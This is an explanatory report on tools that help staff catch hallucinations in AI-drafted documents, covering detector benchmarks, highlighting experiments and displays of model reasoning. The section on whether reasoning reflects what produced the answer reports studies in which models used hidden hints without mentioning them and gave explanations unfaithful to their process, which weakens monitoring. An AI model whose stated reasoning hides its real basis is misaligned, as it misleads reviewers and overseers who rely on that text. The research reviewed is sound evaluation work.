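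A second language model can do the comparison without special training. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) gave the request, the source and the finished text to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and told it to list the shortest passages that the source did not support. Every model in the study scored higher overall when allowed to reason before answering.

Asking a model how confident it is in its own answer takes even less computation and needs no source. But *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of these confidence ratings varied strongly with the task and the model.

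Comparing a draft with its source cannot expose an error already in the source. To check references, the detector needs a list or catalogue to compare them with. Deloitte's staff had supplied a full source list, so a detector could have flagged any book cited in the report that was not on it.

### The model's internal activity

A language model processing a text gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token affects the next step. Ogasa and Arase (2025) expected hallucinated words to show unusual attention patterns, so in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* they trained a classifier on three measurements for each token: how much attention it receives from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread among them, and how evenly the token's own attention is spread over earlier ones. They took the measurements from a second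 model that processed the source and the finished draft, so their method also works on text from models whose attention weights aren't accessible.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, as a substitute for collecting many answers that takes less computation. However, Li and colleagues found that access to internal activity raised the best results a detector could reach but did not improve results consistently. They scored whole answers, so their results don't show how well a tool would highlight specific passages within an answer.

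### How accurately detectors mark the wrong words

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely flags matched the hallucinated text. The score was the number of characters that were both flagged and hallucinated, divided by the number that were either flagged or hallucinated. On English answers, a trained classifier scored 71 percent and a language model acting as judge scored 40 percent. People who marked a sample of the same answers agreed with one another at 77 percent, so a score near 100 is not a realistic target.

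Three different methods based on word probability all scored exactly 45.69 percent. This suggests that they marked the same text, perhaps the whole of every answer, so the score may mean very little. If they did mark everything, the judge did worse than a program that highlights all text. The classifier had an advantage over the judge because GPT-4o had labelled both the classifier's training texts and the test texts.

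Huang and Lane's benchmark covers 6,461 texts, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages labeled as hallucinated, or 74.9 percent. On average, flags that were too long included 23 extra words, and flags that were too short missed 31.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, sorted the 2,524 misses and classed 64 percent as labelling errors, such as a marked passage that the source did support. Leaving those out would raise the share of passages touched to about 89 percent. That figure is probably too high, because nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, and it reviewed only the misses, so faulty labels among the hits still count as successes. Many of the remaining misses were subtle, as when a summary turned a single example into a general rule. The 74.9 percent figure also does not account for false alarms, since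 a program that highlighted every word would touch every passage.

False alarms lower precision, the share of flags that are correct. On FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models, GPT-5-mini's flags had a precision of 51 percent and a recall (the share of errors flagged) of 36 percent. When the flags covered whole sentences, precision rose to 55 percent and recall to 47 percent. Whole sentences are easier to flag correctly, but the reviewer then has to find the wrong word in each one.

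Scores also depend on how researchers average them. On RAGTruth's summaries, Huang and Lane give LettuceDetect a precision of 70 percent and a recall of 72. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained their own version on the same collection and got 60 and 36. Much of the gap probably comes from how error-free texts are scored. Huang and Lane score each text separately and average the results, which imply that a detector gets a perfect score for any error-free text it leaves unflagged. Only 204 of the 900 summaries in the RAGTruth test contain a hallucination, so under that method a program that never flagged anything would score about 77 percent.

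Yamada and Arase instead add up the marks across all the texts, which would give that program a recall of zero. Their method is a better guide for an office whose drafts are mostly sound. Ogasa and Arase's scores, which also come from RAGTruth, appear to be totals of the same kind:

| Detector | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall | Answers: precision | Answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
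| LettuceDetect, as trained by Yamada and Arase | 60% | 36% | 67% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to list errors | 64% | 38% | 45% | 36% |
| Ogasa and Arase's attention classifier | 51% | 40% | 57% | 54% |
| Yamada and Arase's own method | 43% | 38% | 41% | 83% |

All four missed at least 60 percent of the hallucinated text in summaries, so a reviewer who checked only the highlighted passages would have missed it too.

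Trained detectors can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. In Huang and Lane's tests, one classifier was trained on texts of which 96 percent contained at least one error. It flagged far too much in RAGTruth's summaries, where only 3 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-5-mini's results varied less across tasks.

But *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for computer code. Large language models acting as judges had a precision of only 11 to 14 percent, against 60 percent for a much smaller model trained for the job. The judges mostly flagged correct new code as unsupported. A policy draft could cause similar trouble if staff asked for recommendations, because new proposals won't appear in the source either. The test favoured the trained model, because a program had inserted most of the errors, as in its training data. On RAGTruth, which contains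 errors that models made on their own, the trained model's precision was still 60 percent and its recall was 55 percent.

### Showing the source passage beside the flag

Yamada and Arase's method hides each word of the draft in turn and searches the source for the word that best fits the gap. If the best match scores below 0.68, the method flags the hidden word. A tool could then show the reviewer the closest source word beside the flag.

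In one example, a draft said that a disability law applied to employers with "twenty or more employees", while the source said "four to fifteen". The method flagged "twenty" and matched it to "four", so a reviewer could resolve the discrepancy in seconds.

The method misses most contradictions. It found 15.8 percent of the text that plainly contradicted the source, compared with 75.8 percent of the text that plainly had no basis in it. A contradiction usually resembles the passage it conflicts with, so the hidden word gets a good match. Another draft said that a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws when it had opposed them. The method matched the right words, but their score of 0.787 was too high to trigger a flag.

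One of the two researchers also rated the matches for 700 words. For words the source supported, 77 percent of the matches were useful. Of 41 words that contradicted the source, the method failed to flag 32 and gave a useful match for only five. A doctor could not rely on such a display to catch "50 mg" where the transcript has "5 mg".

Ogasa and Arase's classifier had the same weakness in summaries, where it found fewer than 20 percent of the words that plainly contradicted the source. It found about 65 percent in descriptions of businesses written from structured data. An office that drafts from forms or databases might therefore get better warnings than one that drafts from conversations.

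### Why most flags can be wrong when errors are rare

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 1,000 sentences, of which 20 are false. A detector with a recall of 75 percent flags 15 of the false ones. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that it flags 5 percent of the true sentences, it flags 49 of the other 980. Only 15 of the 64 flags are right, so precision is about 23 percent. In general, if r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of sentences that are false:

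precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Higher recall improves precision only slightly. With the 97 percent recall that HLTH reported for Abridge's check and the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, precision would be 28 percent. For half the flags to be right at the original recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.5 percent. If a better drafting model halved the number of false sentences to ten, the original detector's precision would drop to 13 percent.

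The same thing happens with measured figures. About 2.9 percent of the tokens in Ogasa and Arase's test summaries were hallucinated. Their classifier's precision of 51 percent and recall of 39.5 percent imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.1 percent. If hallucinated tokens were half as common, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 34 percent.

Recall may change, though. In summaries where no more than 2 percent of the tokens were hallucinated, both versions of the attention classifier and a fine-tuned language model scored zero, meaning they correctly marked no hallucinated tokens. A summary of average length in that group would have had fewer than three hallucinated tokens.

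Even at 23 percent precision, a flag is useful, because a flagged sentence in the example is almost 12 times as likely to be false as an average one. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, a flagged sentence is worth checking if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless check (49 / 15). For an unflagged sentence, the figure is about 186, because only five of the remaining 936 are false. A reviewer who checks only the flagged sentences can catch at most 15 of the 20 errors, so the reviewer's catch rate can't exceed the detector's recall.

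### Moving the threshold

With a lower threshold, the detector finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same detector.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
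| Middle | 75% | 5% | 15 | 49 | 23% | 5 |
| Low | 90% | 15% | 18 | 147 | 11% | 2 |

At two minutes per check, the reviewer spends 40 minutes at the high threshold, a little over two hours at the middle one and five and a half hours at the low one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches three more errors but requires 101 more checks, or more than an hour for each additional error. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for background paragraphs, and a tool could use a different threshold for each.

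Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally. Yamada and Arase chose 0.68 this way. An office that considers a missed error far worse than a wasted check would want more flags than that threshold gives. Some detectors have no threshold to adjust. For example, a language model told to list unsupported passages returns no scores, so to get more or fewer flags, staff would have to reword the instructions and measure the results again.

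All of these calculations assume that reviewers check every flag, even after most of the earlier ones have turned out to be wrong.

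## Do people catch more errors when doubtful passages are highlighted?

Highlighting a doubtful passage usually helps people find errors in it. But readers who rely on highlights may read the rest of the draft less carefully and miss more of the errors that the software didn't mark.

### An experiment with Accenture's researchers

MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights on Accenture professionals who do business research. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the study's design and results. The study had 140 participants, according to Chakraborty (2024) in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture developed the tool.

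Participants had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles. For each one they received a ChatGPT draft and the prompt behind it. They could use as much or as little of the draft as they liked and consult any source. The tool had three colours:

- Orange marked statements that might be untrue, which participants should consider removing or replacing.
- Blue text below the draft listed things in the prompt that the draft had left out.
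- Purple marked text that matched the prompt and also matched internal databases or public sources.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a draft with no highlights, with orange and blue highlights, or with highlights in all three colours.

| | No highlights | Orange and blue | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
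| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlights also missed 31 percent more errors than people with them in the first summary and 10 percent more in the second. This means highlights cut missed errors by about 24 percent and 9 percent. The article gives no catch rates for these errors and no margin of uncertainty, and it doesn't explain why the benefit was so much smaller in the second summary.

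The researchers concluded that orange and blue gave the best balance. Adding purple made the work much slower and didn't help participants find more omissions.

The result for omissions is the most striking, because source links and the usual detectors cannot reveal them. This tool could detect them because the prompt specified what the summary should contain. A prompt that only asks for a summary of a transcript would give the tool nothing to check the summary against. Even with a list of missing items under the draft, participants overlooked nearly half of the omissions.

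Participants knew that the tool was hypothetical, and both people and algorithms had chosen what to highlight, so the experiment did not test a working detector. Software alone would probably mark fewer of the errors, since the detectors compared earlier did poorly on summaries. The results are therefore better evidence of how much good highlights can help than of how much available software would help.

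The researchers also planted some errors that they did not highlight. The article doesn't report separately how often each group found these errors, so it doesn't show whether highlights made people neglect the rest of the draft. Any errors people missed were likely to remain in the finished summaries, which were 60 to 80 percent identical to ChatGPT's text.

Participants in all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. The answers don't establish overconfidence, because nobody compared each person's opinion of their own skill with the errors they caught. The orange marks may have pointed people to errors without teaching them how to find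 others.

### When software chooses the highlights

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest detector, which relies on word probability, on computer code. The researchers gave 30 programmers three faulty pieces of AI-written code and up to ten minutes to correct each one. One piece had no highlights, one had its low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on the tokens a programmer would probably need to edit. The researchers had identified those tokens by asking nine other people to correct the same code.

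Low-probability highlights did not help on any measure. The programmers' code passed 30.0 percent of the tests with these highlights, 38.3 percent without highlights and 50.0 percent with highlights on likely edits, but these differences could be due to chance. Programmers finished sooner with highlights on likely edits, taking 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 with low-probability highlights. However, the likely-edit highlights, like Accenture's, had an advantage because people had already found the errors.

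The edits also suggest that highlighting has little effect on what people edit when most flags are wrong. Programmers left 73.9 percent of the low-probability tokens unchanged when they were highlighted, and 76.8 percent when they weren't. Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited had a larger effect, reducing the share left unchanged from 53.5 to 35.3 percent.

Highlighting low-probability words in prose may do harm. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw answers in which less probable words were shaded a darker red. These participants agreed with the AI more often than people who saw plain text (73.0 percent against 67.4 percent). They accepted more of the false answers (57.3 percent against 51.7 percent)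 and more of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

Perhaps people assumed that a false answer with little red highlighting had passed a check, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The researchers deliberately used highlights of ordinary quality, including cases where the model was confident and wrong, so the result is relevant to any office that turns on such a feature without testing it.

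Low-probability highlights worked much better in a shopping task. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars with the help of an AI search tool. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. In the third comparison, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement that the model had given a low probability. Without highlights, 26 percent of people chose correctly, compared with 53 percent when low-probability numbers were highlighted in red and 58 percent when the other numbers were also highlighted in green.

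The improvement came mostly from people asking follow-up questions. Among people who had put the whole comparison into one query, 15 of the 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question after a wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 19 without highlights.

The task was well suited to highlighting. Highlighting only numbers avoids the false alarms that synonyms cause, and the researchers had picked an error to which the model gave a low probability. They also gave the model the correct measurements for later queries, so participants could correct the error by asking one more question. A reviewer who doubts a figure in a policy document may need to read a long report. Even under these conditions, more than 40 percent of the people with highlights chose the wrong car.

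Highlights can also make people reject true statements. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance on the AI but led people to reject more of its correct answers. In a drafted document, a reviewer who deletes a true sentence may create an omission.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether highlighting helps them catch errors. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy on the difficult comparison doubled with highlights, but their ratings of the tool's reliability did not clearly differ. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that people preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to how factual it was. The scores were handmade, so the study tested the display but not a detector. Accenture's closest equivalent, the three-colour version,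 slowed people down. *HILL* (2024) describes a working prototype that highlights hallucinations, but the researchers judged its usefulness from a survey of 17 people and five interviews, without measuring how many errors users caught.

### Do readers stop checking the rest?

The main objection to highlights is that people will treat a passage without one as safe. A reviewer's overall catch rate depends on both kinds of passage:

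catch rate = recall × catch rate on flagged errors + (1 − recall) × catch rate on unflagged errors

Suppose reviewers catch 50 percent of errors without highlights, and with highlights they catch 90 percent of flagged errors but only 20 percent of unflagged ones. If the detector flags 70 percent of the errors, reviewers catch 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20, or 69 percent, overall. If it flags 40 percent, they catch 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20, or 48 percent, which is worse than having no highlights. These rates are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

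Highlights help only if recall is above a certain level:

recall > (unaided rate − rate on unflagged errors) / (rate on flagged errors − rate on unflagged errors)

With the rates above, that level is 30 / 70, or about 43 percent. It depends heavily on how well people check without help. If they caught only a third of errors unaided, like the doctors in the patient-message simulation, a recall of 19 percent would be enough. If they caught 80 percent, the detector would have to flag 86 percent of errors. So the same tool could help a hurried clinic but cause careful editors to miss more errors. Highlights can hardly reduce the number of invented references caught if nobody was looking references up anyway.

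*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) tested highlighting in dictation software. Sixteen people read short paragraphs aloud and then had to click on every mistake in the computer's transcript, where about one word in twelve was wrong. In half of the trials, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for greater doubt, and underlined gaps where a word might be missing.

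| Errors caught | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the software doubted | 81% | 92% |
| Errors the software did not doubt | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

People did 11 points better on the errors that were underlined and 11 points worse on the others. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The overall difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

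Judging by the averages, the software visibly underlined about 62 percent of the errors (0.62 × 92 + 0.38 × 71 = 84). Highlighting raised the catch rate for underlined errors as much as it lowered the rate for the others, so it would make no overall difference at a recall of 50 percent. At the 40 percent recall that the best detector in the earlier comparison reached on summaries, the catch rate would fall by about two points. This estimate is rough because the 40 percent figure measures hallucinated text rather than whole errors, and because the participants had just read the correct words aloud. People reviewing an AI draft often have no such memory to rely on and may depend more on the highlights.

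According to *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), a paper on correcting transcripts from automatic speech recognition (ASR), early evidence showed that confidence scores were either unreliable or only slightly helpful to users.

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, programmers seem to have edited unmarked tokens about as often as they would have without highlights. When the likely edits were highlighted, programmers left 87.1 percent of the other tokens unchanged. In code without highlights, they left 79.3 percent of all tokens unchanged. The difference looks like neglect of unmarked text, but the 79.3 percent includes the tokens that most needed changing. Excluding those, by working back from the paper's averages, raises the figure to about 87 percent.

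One of the coding tasks tested more directly whether programmers neglect code that isn't highlighted. Editing only the highlighted tokens produced code that passed the supplied tests but mishandled a rare case. Three of the nine programmers with those highlights made this mistake, as did two of the 11 with no highlights. The groups are too small to rule out neglect, but they don't show much of it. Programmers can also run their code and see it fail, so they know to keep looking, but someone checking a letter gets no such signal that a sentence is false.

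People who review prose report skipping unmarked text. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check long AI-written texts, such as biographies and accounts of historical events, before handing them on. Each person could make up to five checks per text. For one text, the software labelled sentences as having low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system picked out doubtful details, ranked them and explained what might be wrong with each.

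With the plain labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5 percent of the passages they checked with U-Lens and 62.5 percent with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance.

More precise highlights therefore saved effort, but some participants thought they read less of the text as a result. One admitted not reading the unmarked content very carefully. Another said of an unmarked false sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed. The experiment can't show how many errors this neglect would let through, because both versions had some kind of highlighting and the researchers did not count the errors left in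 the whole text.

### Marks on text that looks correct

Purple in the Accenture experiment and green in the car comparison marked text that the software had some basis for treating as reliable. Such marks could save time by letting reviewers skip sound statements, but a mark on a false statement could lead them to accept it.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the user's question. With these highlights, people under time pressure recognised correct answers faster and more accurately. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right. An answer can repeat the question's facts accurately and still draw a false conclusion from them.

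Green highlights did no visible harm in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, but the wrong measurements there were mostly red. The greater risk is a wrong number with a high probability, which their software would have coloured green. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". A reviewer who thinks this way would deliberately leave green numbers unchecked and miss the error. Leaving sound passages unmarked avoids suggesting that they have been verified, and it was also the faster option at Accenture.

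### "I'm not sure" and other wording

A model's answer can also include words of doubt. In an experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues summarise, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". The more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Developers therefore cannot assume that phrases with the same meaning will work equally well.

Numbers are no easier to interpret. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a confidence of 85 percent to mean that the answer had an 85 percent chance of being right. Others thought that 85 percent of its content was right, or that 85 percent of it came from the cited source. A reviewer who believes that 15 percent of the content is wrong will look for the errors, but one who believes that the answer as a whole is probably right may accept all of it.

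Warren and colleagues' large experiment included confidence labels, percentages, bubbles and wording, but it measured people's impressions of the chatbot, not how many errors they found in a document. It therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch more errors with a phrase or a coloured mark.

Highlights and explanations can work together. In the U-Lens experiment, 17 of the 18 participants said that the explanations helped them identify what was in question in a marked passage. For one of them, a note that a location "might have been confused" was enough to make the sentence worth checking. Another complained about labels that gave no reason: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" But eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive, so a short reason beside the mark may be better than a full explanation.

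Expressing doubt in the wording of a draft has a drawback that highlighting avoids. A highlight can be left out of the signed version without changing the text, but a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" is part of the sentence, so a reviewer has to delete it before sending a letter to a patient or a minister. If they delete it while tidying the style and don't check the claim, they remove the only warning and leave any error in the letter.

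## Does showing the model's reasoning help staff spot fabrications?

Showing a model's reasoning tends to make people more willing to accept its answers. In the experiments that counted wrong answers separately, it seldom helped people reject them. The effect depends a lot on which text a tool shows, because "reasoning" can mean very different things.

### Four kinds of reasoning display

Many current models generate a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. DeepSeek R1, an open model from 2025, lets users read all of it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A tool can also list the searches it ran and the documents it opened, or have the model write a justification after it answers.

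| Display | What a reviewer could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working text | Where the model guessed, and which facts it left out of the draft | Long, and may not reflect what produced the answer |
| Summary of the working text | The main steps, in less time | May drop the sentence that admits a guess |
| List of searches and documents | Whether the tool opened anything that could support the statement | Doesn't show how the model used what it opened |
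| Justification written afterwards | Arguments for the answer | Written to fit an answer that already exists |

Ordinary software can record searches as they happen, so the resulting list of searches is a log of real events. Working texts, summaries and justifications can contain hallucinations because a model generates them word by word, as it does the draft. A model asked to justify an earlier answer can reread that answer, but it has no record of the computation that produced it.

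### A guess exposed and a guess disguised

Suppose a parent asks a government department how long they have to appeal against a school's decision. The department's briefing document discusses appeals but gives no deadline. The model drafts a reply with a 30-day deadline.

The model's full reasoning might include the lines "The briefing has no deadline. Thirty days is common for appeals, so I will use that." A reviewer who reads them will quickly see that the 30-day deadline is a guess, which the draft's wording concealed. A summary of the reasoning could shorten those lines to "Worked out the appeal deadline" and lose the warning. The list of documents the tool opened would include the briefing, which might falsely reassure the reviewer about the deadline.

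But the working text might instead read, "The briefing allows 30 days from the decision letter. The letter is dated 3 March, so the deadline is 2 April." A reviewer who checks the calculation will find it correct. The 30-day period is still invented, but it now appears with a cited source and a calculation, and a reviewer will find the error only by opening the briefing.

In experiments, a model's explanations have both helped people notice its mistakes and misled them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had ChatGPT explain whether claims were true, using passages from Wikipedia. One claim said that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, but its explanation said he died in Massachusetts and named a cemetery in New York. One participant noticed that the explanation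 seemed to agree with the claim. Another claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins, when he was fifth. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for this claim, it attributed "third" to Wikipedia, and some participants believed it.

The argument for showing the model's reasoning is that a reviewer can see a wrong step, as with Hughes. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for managers, recommends showing chain-of-thought reasoning, along with citations and confidence signals, to help users decide whether to trust an output. The reasoning could also reveal some omissions, which source links can't. If it mentions the patient's blood thinner and the letter doesn't, a careful reader might notice.

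### Does the text reflect what produced the answer?

A reasoning text is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for behaviour that doesn't fit the text.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that a model could take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then give other reasons for it. Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer. A reviewer therefore can't be sure that an answer is wrong because a step is wrong, or right because the steps are correct.

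Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic later tested reasoning models, which generate a long working text before answering. They put hints in the prompts and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their working. The models did not always do so (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. One sign of it is a model answering yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than older ones but were "still not entirely faithful".

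More recent work has similar findings. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without a separate working text. The comparison is weak evidence about current products because it used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions, and the three models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1) are now old. The paper also describes work on monitorability, roughly how far an observer can rely on the text to follow what a model is doing. Models can appear faithful and still leave out key factors, and how much they do this varies sharply between model families. An office that changes supplier therefore can't assume the new model's working text is as informative as the old one's.

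Displayed reasoning that doesn't fully reflect how the model produced a draft may still help, because any guess it identifies is worth checking. If 10 of a draft's 100 statements are guesses and the reasoning identifies six, then once the reviewer has dealt with those, four guesses remain among 94 statements, or about 4 percent. If the reasoning identifies only two, eight remain among 98, or about 8 percent, which is little better than the original 10 percent. The less often a model's reasoning identifies its guesses, the less a reviewer can conclude when it identifies none.

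Reasoning can also make an error harder for software to detect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. When the reasoning mentioned the predicted answer more often, the model tended to give that answer a higher probability, even if it was wrong. If drafting models behave the same way, a detector that looks for low-probability words could miss an invented deadline that the reasoning had repeated several times.

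### How explanations affect the acceptance of wrong answers

Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Five groups of 16 each saw something different: the claim alone, ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict, arguments for and against the claim, or the passages and the explanation together. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict.

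| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all the claims, accuracy rose from 59 percent with no help to 74 percent with explanations, about the same as with passages (73 percent). People were also faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim against 2.53 with passages. But average accuracy with explanations was high because ChatGPT judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. When it was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence.

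A better model makes the average even more misleading. If a is the share of explanations that are right, explanations give higher overall accuracy than passages when

87a + 35(1 − a) > 79a + 54(1 − a)

which holds once a is above about 0.70. Above that point, a test of average accuracy favours the display with which people caught fewer of the model's mistakes. ChatGPT in this experiment was GPT-3.5, from 2023. A newer model would be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations might be more convincing.

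The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because people who saw only the claim also didn't see ChatGPT's verdict. Some of the drop from 49 to 35 percent may come from the verdict alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, every response from the fictional assistant Theta included an answer, and half also included an explanation. According to Palod and colleagues, the explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, so an explanation can add to the persuasive effect of a verdict.

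In the earlier interviews for that study, one participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. Contradictions had the opposite effect. ChatGPT once wrote that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted two. People who noticed such contradictions often asked further questions. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction within the explanation was also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting it (40.7 percent). Readers can't use contradictions to spot an invented fact that agrees with everything around it.

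### Showing or hiding a reasoning trace

Palod and colleagues compared most of the displays directly. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of the five displays was shown to 25 people.

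| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Full working text | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the working text | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Justification written afterwards | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, working texts and justifications lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The figures fit this claim for justifications. With the working text, however, people rejected wrong answers just as often as with no display, and they rejected fewer correct ones. In a drafting office, that would mean staff delete less correct content but miss just as many errors.

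Arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. But the gain here was 7.3 points, and each percentage for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of up to roughly 14 points could be due to chance. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one-sided explanations worked better when the model was right. A model told to attack a true statement may invent grounds. For example, ChatGPT argued that more than one spacecraft must have visited Neptune because people had proposed future missions.

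Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the model's reasoning helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer. Half of all the answers in the study were wrong, but when participants found the reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7 percent of the answers correct, and 55.8 percent of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 35.6 percent of the answers correct, and 66.7 percent of their judgements were right. Confusing reasoning may have led some participants to doubt wrong answers.

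*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. When 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, their accuracy was 29 percent higher with a model's explanations than without them, and their confidence was 25 percent higher. The accuracy figure is an average, like Si and colleagues' overall figure, so explanations could raise it just by making people accept more correct answers.

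### Which flaws people notice in the reasoning

People can find many errors in a model's reasoning when asked to look. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, with a picture and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained a planted flaw. Participants then said whether the reasoning had a factual or logical error.

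| Reasoning text | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Two thirds is a good detection rate for hallucinations, but participants had the picture and the description in front of them, so checking took little effort. They also only had to answer yes or no, and the 15.5 percent who objected to sound reasoning suggest that some correct answers were lucky guesses. The low rate for omissions makes it doubtful that many reviewers would notice a fact missing from the reasoning. The experiment did not test whether they would notice that a fact in the reasoning was missing from the draft.

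People reported fewer errors when the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Based on the paper's statistical model, a confident tone would reduce a detection rate of 66 percent to about 55 percent. People's trust in the system and agreement with its judgement hardly changed, so a user survey would not have revealed the effect. People who agreed with the judgement were also less likely to report a flaw. A policy official might likewise read the reasoning less critically when a draft supports their own view.

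The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Participants found the faulty step in 95.5 percent of the plain step-by-step texts that contained an error, but in only 57.1 percent of those that set out a plan before carrying it out. They also wrongly reported errors in 7.7 percent of the correct plain texts and 19.2 percent of the correct planned ones. The planned format was still the most popular, with 13 votes to the runner-up's 11.

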